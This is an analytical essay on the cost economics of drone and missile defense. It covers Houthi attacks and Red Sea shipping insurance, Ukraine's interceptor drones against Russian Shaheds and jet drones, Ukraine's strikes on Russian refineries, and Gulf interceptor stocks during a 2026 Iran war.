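The most useful new weapon was the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), which adds a laser seeker to an old unguided rocket. It costs roughly $30,000, against about $1 million for the radar-guided missile that American fighters would otherwise use. US Air Force F-16s began shooting down Houthi drones with APKWS in 2024, and the Air Force later fitted F-15Es to carry up to 42 of the rockets. Against a Shahed, the cost-exchange ratio falls to around 0.9. The rocket is not very effective against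 fast missiles, and someone has to keep a laser on the target. Fighters also have to be in the air at the right time, and each hour of flight costs tens of thousands of dollars. But because the aircraft can fly to the drone, APKWS was the only cheap weapon that protected an area and not just a single ship.

In 2025 the US Navy put two kinds of interceptor on destroyers escorting the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*: Coyote and Roadrunner, a small jet-powered interceptor that can fly back and land if it isn't used. An SM-2 missile costs about 17 times as much as a Coyote. The ships went to sea after the American bombing campaign had ended, and the Navy has not reported using either weapon against a Houthi drone.

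There is even less combat evidence for lasers. The destroyer USS *Preble* hit a target drone with its HELIOS laser in a 2024 test. Each shot uses only electricity and so costs almost nothing, but the beam has to stay on one drone for seconds, and haze and dust weaken it. Because its range is short, a laser would also mostly defend the ship it is on. Guns and lasers can save a destroyer's missiles for other targets, but they do little to protect a tanker over the horizon.

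### The ships that stayed away

The Houthis don't appear to have hit any American warships in those 174 attacks. By that measure the defense was close to perfect, but the container lines still left the Red Sea. CSIS argues that shipping costs would have risen further if the Houthis had hit merchant ships consistently.

In 2023, container ships with a combined capacity of 1.29 million standard containers passed through the Suez Canal in an average week. By the last week of that year, six weeks after the capture of the *Galaxy Leader*, weekly capacity had fallen to 330,000. From February 2024 to the middle of 2026 it averaged 141,000, or 11 percent of the 2023 level, according to MarineLink. The other container ships sailed around the southern tip of Africa, which adds ten days or more between Asia and northern Europe. Tankers and bulk carriers kept using the Suez route in larger numbers.

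Insurance helps explain why so few hits had such a large effect. Owners pay a war-risk premium, a percentage of the ship's value, for each passage through a dangerous area. Red Sea premiums rose from well under 0.1 percent before the attacks to between 0.7 and 1 percent in early 2024. For a $100 million ship, that is at least $1.4 million for a round trip. Early estimates put the extra fuel cost of a round trip via Africa at about $1 million. The longer route also tied up the ship for weeks but saved the canal tolls, so the two routes cost similar amounts. Sailing around Africa also kept the crew away from the attacks.

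Suppose an attacker spends $1.75 million a month on 50 drones at $35,000 each, and the defense stops all but one, which hits a ship. If 30 ships pass each day, the chance of being hit is about 1 in 900 per voyage, or 0.11 percent. Even if every hit destroyed the ship, a premium of 0.11 percent of the ship's value would cover the expected loss. Insurers charging 1 percent ask for nine times that because they have little history to go on and the attacker could launch ten times as many drones next month. If each ship is worth $50 million, the owners together pay $450 million a month. Some of this is profit for insurers and not a loss to the world, but each owner compares the full premium with the cost of the detour.

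Stopping 98 percent of the drones is therefore not enough in this example. Improving the defense to 99 percent would halve the number of hits, but premiums might hardly fall unless insurers believed the improvement would last. Even when a warship's crew can stop the weapons aimed at it, a shipping line still needs to be confident that the route will be safe next month.

The traffic figures overstate what the Houthis achieved by force. The Houthis attacked no merchant ships between late 2024 and July 2025, yet container traffic stayed near its low. Shipping lines also had less reason than Egypt or their own customers to want a quick return. BIMCO, a shipping association quoted by MarineLink, estimates that the longer voyages raised demand for container ships by about 10 percent, which kept vessels busy and helped support freight rates. Egypt paid a large part of the cost. Its prime minister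 says the turmoil cut canal revenue by more than $6 billion a year (Ncube, 2026, *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says*).

### The American bombing campaign of 2025

The United States had been striking Houthi launch sites and radars since January 2024. On 15 March 2025, after the Houthis threatened to resume attacks on Israeli ships, it began a much heavier campaign that lasted until 6 May. Central Command said in late April that it had hit more than 800 targets, and that ballistic missile launches had fallen by 69 percent and drone attacks by 55 percent. American forces also bombed the Ras Isa oil port to cut off the Houthis' main source of fuel and some of their revenue, according to *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'* (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026). The Houthi-run health ministry said the strike killed more than 70 people.

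American news organizations, citing officials, put the cost of the campaign at over $1 billion. The Houthis shot down seven Reapers, large reusable drones in the same class as the TB2 but worth about $30 million each. Two F/A-18s, worth more than $60 million each, fell into the sea, one of them when it slid off the carrier *Harry S. Truman* during what officials described as a hard turn to avoid Houthi fire. The nine aircraft were worth at least $330 million. Seven and a half weeks of bombing cost considerably more than all the SM-2s and SM-6s the Navy had fired in more than a year. The expense would have been worthwhile only if the bombing had removed the need for more interceptors.

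Oman brokered a truce that ended the campaign. The Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships, and the United States stopped bombing. The truce left out Israel and ships with Israeli connections, and it did not reopen the route to non-American shipping. Two months later the Houthis sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. The truce did hold between the Houthis and the United States, and in September 2026 the Houthis reportedly still intended to honor it, according to gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026).

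### The blockade of 2026

For almost five months after the Iran war began in February 2026, the Houthis largely left merchant ships alone. Their truce with Saudi Arabia, in place since 2022, broke down in July, and on 20 July they declared a naval blockade of the kingdom. Saudi Arabia was especially vulnerable then because Iran had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the Saudis were piping about 4 million barrels of oil a day to the Red Sea instead.

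In the first few days of the blockade, insurance premiums rose on the threat of attack alone, then rose again after a tanker was hit. The war-risk premium had been about 0.3 percent the week before. On Tuesday it reached 0.75 percent, although the Houthis had yet to strike a tanker, as MarineLink's *Shipping Insurance Costs for Red Sea Voyages Surge After Houthi Attacks* (2026) reports. Three tankers carrying Saudi oil to China and India turned around that day, and five more changed course on Wednesday, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea* (2026). Overnight a missile hit the Saudi tanker *Encelia* and set it on fire. By Thursday the premium was over 1 percent, and as high as 3 percent for some Saudi-linked voyages.

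The announcement added about $450,000 to the cost of a passage for a $100 million tanker, and the hit added at least another $250,000. The announcement was credible because of what the Houthis had done in the previous two years, so its effect depended on resources they had already spent. Within a week, traffic through Bab el-Mandeb had fallen by 56 percent (Rahman, *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo*, 2026). UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British naval office that collects reports from merchant ships, listed only three attacks on Red Sea shipping in 2026 up to 7 August (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026).

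Missiles and boats again did most of the damage. Anti-ship missiles reportedly hit another Saudi tanker, the *NCC Ghazal*, and forced it to turn back. In early August an Indian cargo vessel sank after an uncrewed boat apparently hit it, though nobody claimed the attack (Schuler, *Indian Cargo Vessel Sinks After Apparent Attack Near Yemen*, 2026). On 11 August four sailors died aboard a small cargo ship, the *Tihamah*. Yemen's government blamed three ballistic missiles (Xinhua, *4 crew members reportedly killed in attack on cargo ship off Yemen*, 2026). A drone then injured three coast guards who had come to rescue the crew, according to Yemeni military sources (MarineLink, *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack*, 2026). By mid-August, more than 25 missile impacts had closed the Yemeni port of Mokha (Schuler, *Cargo Ship Destroyed in New Attack Off Yemen*, 2026).

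Drone attacks on a pipeline may have kept more oil off the Red Sea than any drone aimed at a tanker. On 11 September Saudi Arabia shut its pipeline to the Red Sea after drone attacks that it said came from Iraq. Almost two weeks later, tankers had still not resumed loading at Yanbu, the main port at the end of the pipeline. A drone that flies to preset coordinates is much better suited to hitting a pipeline than a ship, because a pipeline can't move. MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026) reports that insurers were by then asking around 3 percent for Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu and up to 7 percent for ports further south. The rate for Hormuz was 6 to 9 percent, but one shipping executive considered it the easier route, because American forces offered some protection there and nobody did in the Red Sea.

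Meanwhile, container ships were returning to the Suez Canal. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, which run a joint network, announced the first returning service on 6 July, two weeks before the blockade, and kept adding more after it. *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services* (Schuler, 2026) reports the latest three in mid-November. In early October, weekly container capacity through the canal was 753,000, or 52 percent of that in the same weeks of 2023. The two companies have said they will turn back if the fighting spreads.

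Container lines stayed away from the Red Sea during much quieter months but returned during a new round of attacks, probably because the Houthis had become more predictable. The Houthis said they would attack only Saudi shipping, and they advertise a free service through which other ships can request safe passage. Nobody has independently confirmed that ships use it, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to merchant crews (JMIC 2026). Blockading one country's ships takes fewer weapons than blockading everyone's, and it gives other countries less reason to send warships.

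Canal traffic is also a poor guide to safety in Bab el-Mandeb. Suez revenue in July was 42 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because the threat in the southern Red Sea and the closure of Hormuz led more ships to use the canal, according to gCaptain's *Suez Canal Revival Gathers Pace as Hormuz Crisis Reroutes Ships* (2026). A tanker that loads at Yanbu and sails north adds to canal traffic without passing through the strait. About 28 ships a day passed through the strait in early November, down from 35 the week before and still below the pre-blockade level.

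The Houthis have since combined the blockade with the older method of seizing territory. In September they captured Mokha and moved onto islands around the strait. The islands make their simplest weapons more useful. A drone flying at 180 km/h crosses the strait in less than ten minutes. A ship moves less than 5 km in that time, so its crew has little time to react and the drone's operator has a much smaller area to search. In late November, after a reported Saudi strike on Ras Isa, the Houthis threatened to attack Jeddah and other Saudi ports.

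## Long-range drones over Ukraine and Russia, and the search for a cheap defense

Russia and Ukraine both send one-way attack drones at power stations, refineries, factories and air bases hundreds of kilometers behind the front. Neither side can take land this way, but each is trying to do damage faster than the other can repair it. A defense therefore has to be affordable every night. Ukraine took about three years to find a cheap way to shoot down Russia's propeller-driven Shaheds in large numbers. It worked well for about half a year, until Russia changed the drones.

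### How the attacks grew

Russia launched about 200 Shaheds a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, according to CSIS. By then about 110 a week were hitting something, nearly ten times the previous year's average. Launches had grown almost as fast, so Ukraine was still stopping a similar share. Russia launched the drones from sites as far apart as Crimea and the Bryansk region, north of Ukraine, so Ukraine couldn't concentrate its defenses on one route.

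Russia could do this because it no longer depended on Iran for finished drones. Its main drone factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, mass-produces them with Chinese parts and was still adding assembly buildings in 2026, as Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones*.

Many of the drones Russia launches at Ukraine are decoys meant to distract the defenders. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 percent were decoys.

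The number of drones Russia uses each month has grown little since the middle of 2025, though the drones have changed much more. Anokhin puts the peak at 203 drones a day in July 2025, or about 6,300 for the month. Russia's night attacks in November 2026 involved 6,421.

### Microphones, machine guns and false signals

A Shahed flying low stays below a radar's horizon until it is fairly close, so Ukraine set up tens of thousands of acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of its loud piston engine. When several sensors detect the same drone, software can work out its position and heading. Delta, the system that merges reports from many kinds of sensor, then shows the track to crews further along the route. Civilians add sightings through a phone app called ePPO.

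The crews on that route were at first mostly mobile machine-gun teams, which used some 50,000 people. They succeeded 35 to 40 percent of the time, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Machine guns also can't shoot very high, and by June 2025 Russia was flying its Shaheds at high altitude, as Kunyzkyj (2025) describes in *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?*.

Ukraine also interferes with the satellite navigation that Shaheds rely on. Terzi and Khomovska (2026), in a history of Ukraine's air defense for the Snake Island Institute in Kyiv, distinguish jamming from spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the drone can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that sends the drone in the wrong direction. Ukraine's Pokrova system spoofs over large areas. During an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones turned back toward Russia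 or strayed into Belarus. Spoofing also causes people's phones to sometimes show the wrong location during air raids.

Electronic warfare is about the cheapest defense Ukraine has, since it uses no ammunition. On some nights it neutralizes nearly half the drones, an air force spokesman said in Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026), but on others it stops far fewer. Russia has fitted its drones with antennas that can filter out signals from the direction of a jammer. It also links drones into mesh networks, in which each one relays signals to the next over more than 120 km. Ukrainian commanders say this helps the drones get past the jamming.

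### From a dot on a screen to an impact

Interceptor drones are typically 3D-printed plastic domes with four propellers and a block of explosive inside. They can reach Shaheds flying too high for machine guns, and they cost far less than missiles. Reuters spent a night in March 2026 with one of about a thousand crews that fly them. The crew's four soldiers worked from the back of a van, watching a screen.

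An engagement begins when a radar picks up a possible Shahed or a neighboring unit passes on the Shahed's track. If the crew isn't already in position, it has to drive there. It then prepares and launches an interceptor, and the pilot steers toward the target's position on the radar display. Radar can bring the interceptor close, but the pilot has to see the Shahed through the interceptor's camera before hitting it or setting off the charge next to it. The crew has only a few minutes to do all this before the Shahed flies out of range.

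The camera is the main limitation in bad weather. The crew's commander, Borys, recalled launching ten times one night without finding a single Shahed. On the night of the visit, fog made the crew give up altogether. Russia has made the final chase harder by mounting infrared spotlights on the backs of some drones to dazzle the pursuing pilot, and a few Shaheds carry air-to-air missiles to shoot back, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defense ministry adviser quoted in *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor*.

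A commander in Lazar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, said in the same article that interceptor crews needed better radar more than anything else. Without a good radar track, the pilot has to search a large, dark sky through a small camera, with a battery that lasts minutes. Crews also depend on communications. According to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026), restrictions on American satellite services in October 2026 showed how much the Ukrainian defense relied on them.

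Good pilots are scarce too, but they don't have to be in the field. Some now fly interceptors over the internet and switch between video feeds from several regions, while soldiers on site set up the drones and antennas. A pilot whose region is quiet can then help defend another that is under attack.

### What a kill costs

Ukraine's then commander-in-chief told reporters that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones of various types. Each interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, so at roughly four launches per kill, a kill costs between $12,600 and $21,000, or 36 to 60 percent of the price of a $35,000 Shahed.

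Officials usually give a better success rate. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts it above 60 percent, which would mean fewer than two launches per kill. In January Zelenskyy gave a range from 40 percent for some models to 90 percent for others. The February figures work out to only 24 percent. The official rates may be higher because they leave out flights on which the pilot never found a target, like the ten by Borys's crew. Those flights still cost money, so it is safer to budget for four launches per kill.

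Even at that rate the interceptor is cheaper than the Shahed, which is true of no missile in Ukraine's arsenal. But the advantage disappears against decoys. If a decoy costs $10,000, which is a guess, Ukraine spends $1.30 to $2.10 to shoot down each dollar's worth of decoy.

Borys told Reuters that using even 50 interceptors on one Shahed would be worth it, because the Shahed could destroy something far more valuable. Fifty interceptors at $3,000 each cost $150,000, more than four times as much as the Shahed. That is sensible for a single Shahed heading for a substation, but if Ukraine had to do it for 5,000 drones a month, it would need 250,000 interceptors.

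Ukraine's factories were making about 45,000 interceptors a month in January 2026, by an estimate that Terzi and Khomovska cite. They had made 100,000 in all of 2025. The monthly figure fits the defense ministry's report of 1,500 deliveries a day, but it is about seven times the 6,300 sorties flown in February. Some of the remaining interceptors may have been stored for later attacks. Still, a thousand crews would average only about six sorties each that month. By then, the supply of interceptors was probably less of a constraint than finding a Shahed within reach in weather clear enough to see it.

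A crew whose interceptors reach 20 km can in principle cover about 1,260 square kilometers, so some 400 crews could cover the land that Ukraine controls with no overlap. If poor radar or a weak connection to the interceptor cuts the reach to 10 km, covering the same land takes four times as many crews. Better sensors can therefore greatly reduce the number of crews needed.

### The spring of 2026

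In February 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, set a target of stopping 95 percent of Russia's long-range drones. The rate that month was just over 85 percent, and Fedorov said it had reached 90 percent by April.

Interceptor drones accounted for 40 percent of the drones brought down in April, up from around a quarter in the winter, according to Yuriy Cherevashenko, a senior air force commander. In February, they were already responsible for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv. Crews flew about 9,800 interceptor sorties in March, nearly 55 percent more than in February.

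Harasym and colleagues report that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. This looks too low as a total for the year. Interceptors destroyed more than 1,500 in February alone, and a defense ministry adviser said a single model had shot down over 3,000 Shaheds by 23 April, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). The figure would make more sense as the number for May alone, which would be more than double February's.

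Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11 to 17 May, and then its attacks shrank. Harasym and colleagues conclude from this that Ukraine had gained the advantage. That may well be true, but Russia was also switching factory space to a different kind of drone, which could explain some of the decline.

### Why Russia switched to jets

The first interceptor model to destroy a Shahed did so in early 2025, but it stopped being useful after four months because Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 km/h to more than 200. Ukraine's designers responded with interceptors that could fly at up to 300 km/h. Russia couldn't easily beat that speed with a piston engine and propeller, so it needed a jet.

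The Geran-3, which appeared in early 2025, was basically a Geran-2 with a small Chinese jet engine. Meduza reports that it flew at 300 to 350 km/h, well below the 550 to 600 km/h that CSIS had given. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026) reports that the Geran-4 has an engine with twice the thrust and cruises at 350 to 500 km/h. But a Geran-4 flies only about 850 km, less than half as far as the longest-range Shaheds, and costs at least twice as much.

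Ukraine recorded 180 jet-powered Shaheds in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first five months of 2026. Russia launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, by Harasym and colleagues' count. The increase may have been more gradual than the June and July figures suggest. Cherevashenko said in April that jets already made up 15 to 20 percent of Shaheds, which probably means more than 350 a month. By late August, Russia was building more Geran-4s and Geran-5s than Geran-2s.

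A jet-powered drone leaves an interceptor crew much less time. Suppose a drone comes into view 20 km away and the crew needs two minutes to react and launch. At 180 km/h the drone arrives in 400 seconds, which leaves the interceptor 280 seconds to fly, enough to cover 23 km at 300 km/h. A jet-powered drone flying at 450 km/h arrives in 160 seconds, so the same interceptor has 40 seconds and can cover only 3.3 km.

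The crew also has to be in the right place. An interceptor that is faster than its target can chase it from any direction until the battery runs out. A slower one can only meet the target from ahead. If the interceptor's speed is $v$, the target's speed is $u$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the target's course and the line from the target to the interceptor, a slower interceptor can reach a target flying straight only when it starts ahead of it and

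$$\sin\theta \le \frac{v}{u}$$

For an interceptor flying at 300 km/h and a target at 450 km/h, that angle is about 42 degrees on either side of the target's course. A pilot who misses can't make a second pass because the jet is already pulling away.

Acoustic sensors are also less useful against jets. Engineers built them to recognize piston engines, and sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km. In that time, a Geran-2 moves roughly 700 meters, while a jet at 500 km/h moves 2 km.

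None of this surprised specialists. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), published on 1 March, already described jets flying at 400 to 500 km/h and interceptors that reached only around 350, with no quick solution expected. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to prepare. That seems fair about production, though the leaders were also trying to supply enough ordinary interceptors to get through the winter.

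### What stops a jet, and at what price

Ukraine has since got much better at shooting jets down:

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Jets stopped | Jets that got through | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | About 1,230 | Not given |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% | About 1,300 | 89% |
| November, night attacks only | 2,809 | 73% | 747 | 89% |
| 22 to 28 November | About 1,100 | 77% | 255 | 91% |
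| Early December | Not given | At least 80% | Not given | 95 to 100% |

The September figures come from Zelenskyy and the December ones from Mykhailo Drapatyi, the new commander-in-chief. Both appear in Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The Armed Forces of Ukraine published the October rates and the total number of Shaheds but not the number of jets, which can be calculated from the other figures. The November percentages use Owl Insight's counts, and those for the last full week of the month are the General Staff's. The rows don't all count the same things. For example, Owl Insight leaves out daytime attacks, and some of the figures for slower drones include decoys.

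The number of jets getting through has fallen much less than the interception rate has risen, because Russia was launching far more of them by late November. Between 40 and 50 got through each day in September, compared with 36 a day in the last full week of November. Drapatyi said that even the 20 percent still getting through is "a bloody awful situation for us".

The interception rate in a single raid can be much higher than the average. On 30 September, Ukraine shot down or jammed 84 percent of the jet-powered Shahed drones in one daytime attack, a record at the time, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The rate for all of September was 55 percent.

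Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones, and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for them and for its Soviet-built MiGs. Ukraine shot down 2,062 jet drones in November's night attacks, so the F-16s' share would be about 825. If each took one heat-seeking missile at around $450,000, the missiles would have cost about $370 million. At $100,000 each, all 2,809 jet drones that Russia launched in those attacks would have cost about $280 million. Ukraine would therefore have spent more to stop fewer than a third of the drones than Russia spent on all of them, without counting fuel, maintenance or the risk to pilots.

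This figure is probably too high. The air force says an F-16 can down as many as ten Shaheds in a night. F-16s normally carry no more than six air-to-air missiles, so pilots must sometimes use guns or cheaper rockets, or land to rearm. But the figure still shows why Ukraine can't rely on fighters for long.

The cheap alternative is a faster interceptor drone. Yevhen Khmara, by then the defense minister, said in August that Ukraine had tested four models that could potentially catch a jet and now needed to build thousands of them. One jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, had already entered service. Ukraine also began testing low-cost interceptor missiles in May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine developing new low-cost way to down Russian Shahed-type drones* (2026). Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defense committee, thinks such weapons can be designed, but that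 the hard part is making them cheaply in large numbers (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026)).

Cheap interception is also getting more expensive. Mukhina's article puts the minimum cost of stopping a jet at $2,000, but the figure in its headline is $25,000. The higher figure is more plausible if crews need several interceptors per kill or a model with a more powerful engine. Even at $25,000, stopping a $100,000 jet would be a good trade for Ukraine.

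### How long a cheap defense lasts

Ukraine's units were receiving interceptors in large numbers by December 2025, and Russia was launching jets in large numbers by July 2026. For about seven months in between, Ukraine had enough of a weapon that cost less than the drone it destroyed and worked against most of the drones Russia was sending. The first interceptor model had lasted only four months and was never available in large numbers.

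How much of the time a defender has a cheap answer depends on how fast each side reacts. Suppose Russia takes $T_R$ months to get around a Ukrainian measure, and Ukraine then takes $T_U$ months to field a new one. If this keeps repeating, the share of time in which Ukraine has a cheap defense that works is

$$\frac{T_R}{T_R + T_U}$$

If Russia needs six months to adapt and Ukraine needs twelve, Ukraine has a cheap defense a third of the time. Cutting Ukraine's delay to three months would raise that share to two-thirds. Making the interceptor 20 percent cheaper would save money but wouldn't change the share, so it would be worth paying more for a design that factories can modify quickly.

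A defense can become less effective without becoming useless, and the formula doesn't account for this. Ukraine's older interceptors remain useful against propeller-driven drones, which Russia still launches by the thousands and Drapatyi now calls "no longer a problem for us". Ukraine's missiles can still stop jet-powered drones, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that these drones threaten the cheap layer of the defense that keeps the rest affordable.

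Russia also exchanged a drone that cost $35,000 to $50,000 and could fly up to 2,000 km for one that costs $100,000 or more and has less than half the range. A defender benefits from forcing its enemy to buy more expensive weapons, even if its own costs later rise again. Russia seems prepared to pay the higher price. Zelenskyy said in September that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If half of that went to jet drones at $100,000 each, Russia could launch about 160 a day, the rate it reached in the last full week of November.

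Russia has begun fitting attack drones with jammers to break the links that cheap interceptors need, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The same article describes Ukraine's test of an interceptor that automated most of an engagement, which should make it less dependent on such a link.

### Damage on the ground

Interception rates don't measure how much damage is done by the drones that get through. Reuters reports that more than 1,000 of about 6,500 long-range drones got through in March 2026, and that attacks like these have left millions of Ukrainians without heating and lighting.

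Both missiles and drones have damaged Ukraine's power grid. Between March and June 2024, Russia knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needed at its winter peak, and missiles did much of the damage to the large power plants. A Shahed's warhead is better suited to attacking transformers and switching equipment, which are exposed, hard to replace and spread over hundreds of sites. In January 2026, a combined missile and drone attack left around half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heat, according to the city's mayor.

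Damage to a grid accumulates if repair crews can't keep up, so a small change in the interception rate can matter a lot. In an invented example, Russia launches 6,000 drones a month, one in thirty of those that get through destroys a transformer, and Ukraine can replace 25 transformers a month. If Ukraine stops 85 percent of the drones, it loses 30 transformers a month and the grid gets steadily worse. If it stops 90 percent, it loses 20 and the grid recovers. The example shows why Fedorov cared so much about the difference between 85 and 95 percent.

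The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025, and 2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022. The number of long-range drones launched per day rose much less. Part of the increase in deaths probably comes from jets, which get through more often, but Fenbert also points to ballistic missiles, and the UN's total includes deaths from shelling, bombs and small drones near the front.

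### Ukraine's strikes inside Russia

Ukraine's first known long-range drone strike on Russia hit an oil refinery in the Rostov region on 22 June 2022. The drone was probably a converted civilian model. Two years later such attacks were routine, and Ukraine had hit refineries, air bases, industrial plants and a site where Russia makes attack drones, according to Wavell Room's *Ukraine’s One Way Attack Drones* (2024). Almost all of these drones flew the whole way from Ukraine. Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was an exception, using small drones launched from trucks near Russian air bases.

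The campaign is now very large, though nobody outside the Ukrainian military knows its exact size. Russia's defense ministry reported destroying 19,105 Ukrainian drones in October 2026 and 15,848 in November, including 1,441 in one night. The claimed total for those two months, 34,953, exceeds the 30,000 long-range drones that Ukraine had planned to build in all of 2025. Owl Insight considers the ministry's data almost certainly manipulated, because videos keep showing hits that the official reports leave out.

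Prices also suggest that the count is too high or includes many smaller drones. The FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range models, reportedly costs about $55,000. Nearly 16,000 of them would cost around $870 million, a lot for Ukraine to spend in one month. But even if only half of the drones in the Russian figure were long-range, Ukraine would have launched more in November than Russia did.

Russia probably intercepts a high share of Ukraine's long-range drones, though the exact share is unknown. In *Precise mass in action* (*RUSI Journal*), Plichta (2025) studied the strikes on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm even though air defenses could shoot the drones down. A drone that defenders usually shoot down can still be a good weapon if it is cheap enough and its target is valuable enough. Plichta argues that earlier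 research missed the drones' strategic value because it concentrated on a few types and assumed that defenders could stop them easily. Calcara and colleagues' work on large drones like the TB2 fits this description fairly well.

Refineries are good targets for this reason. They are large, immobile and full of flammable fuel, and a modest warhead can wreck a distillation column that takes months to replace. The International Energy Agency estimated in October 2025 that the attacks had cut Russian refining by about 500,000 barrels a day, close to a tenth of the total. Russia restricted gasoline exports, and drivers in some regions faced shortages. The state lost less than the refineries did, because Russia could export some of the crude oil it couldn't refine. Refineries also had spare units, and repair crews often got damaged ones running again within weeks, so Ukraine had to attack repeatedly.

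Oil refineries, chemical plants and other industrial sites still made up most of Ukraine's targets in November 2026. Russia's attacks that month concentrated on energy, transport and public infrastructure. Both sides are mainly attacking each other's economies, but Russia has a much larger area to protect.

The Pantsir, Russia's standard short-range air defense system, can hit targets up to about 20 km away. Covering the 4 million square kilometers of European Russia would take more than 3,000 of them with no overlap, and hills and trees would still hide low-flying drones from many. Russia could instead guard the border and the front line, where it would need only 50 Pantsirs, placed 40 km apart, for every 2,000 km. But Ukraine can send a hundred drones across at one point, where at most two Pantsirs, with 12 missiles each, could fire at them. This is like the half-built wall that Garfinkel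 and Dafoe describe, except that the defense is thin along the whole line.

Russia has to choose what to defend. It can put several layers of air defense around Moscow and its most important air bases, but it also has dozens of refineries, hundreds of fuel depots and many factories, and Ukraine can look for the least protected ones. Longer-range drones make the choice harder, because doubling a drone's range roughly quadruples the area it can reach. In October 2025 Ukrainian drones reached a refinery in Tyumen, in Siberia, about 2,000 km from the border. Any launcher that Russia sends there can't protect a refinery closer to Ukraine.

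## Interceptor stocks and production: the Gulf in the 2026 Iran war

The Arab states of the Gulf are small compared with Russia, and they had bought some of the world's best air defenses before Iran attacked them in 2026. They could afford more, but factories make interceptor missiles slowly, so a country at war has to fight mostly with the missiles it already owns.

### How long a stock lasts

If a defender starts with $S$ interceptors, uses $u$ a day and receives $r$ a day, then

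$$\text{days of defense} = \frac{S}{u - r}$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Stock | Used per day | Delivered per day | Days of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40 | 2 | 26 |
| Three times the deliveries | 1,000 | 40 | 6 | 29 |
| Twice the stock | 2,000 | 40 | 2 | 53 |
| Half the use | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 56 |

Tripling deliveries makes the stock last only three days longer, because deliveries are tiny compared with what the crews fire. Halving use makes it last more than twice as long. Crews can use fewer missiles by firing one at each target instead of two, or by leaving drones to other weapons. An air force can also reduce the number needed by destroying launchers. If use falls as low as deliveries, the stock never runs out. Production matters much more in the years before a war, when every missile the factory makes adds to the stock.

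At $4 million a missile, the starting case costs $160 million a day. A rich country could pay that for months, but paying more wouldn't get it the missiles much sooner. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that the first missile from a new American order used to arrive after about 24 months and now takes 36 or more, and that finishing the order takes another year.

### Thirty-nine days of attacks

The first phase of the war lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran's attacks were heaviest at the start. It had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones by the end of the fourth day, according to CSIS. A week into the war, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and missile launches by 90 percent.

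The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the main target in the Gulf. Its defense ministry published running totals, which show the same early drop:

| Total since 28 February | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 174 | 8 | 689 |
| 31 March | 433 | 19 | 1,977 |
| 8 April | 537 | 26 | 2,256 |

The UAE faced an average of 58 ballistic missiles and 230 drones a day in the first three days, then about 10 missiles and 42 drones a day until the ceasefire. Iran fired 137 of the missiles on the first day. Binnie noted in *Iran conflict 2026* in mid-March that the missile attacks had stopped shrinking after the third day. They increased again at the end of March.

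Iran's attacks varied by country. By the second day Bahrain had counted 61 missiles and only 34 drones, according to TradeArabia, whereas drones made up four-fifths of what Iran fired at the UAE. Attacks on Saudi Arabia began slowly and increased after the first week. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles that the Saudis reported intercepting were heading for oil facilities or the oil-producing Eastern Province. Kuwait reported a new surge in attacks on the fifteenth day.

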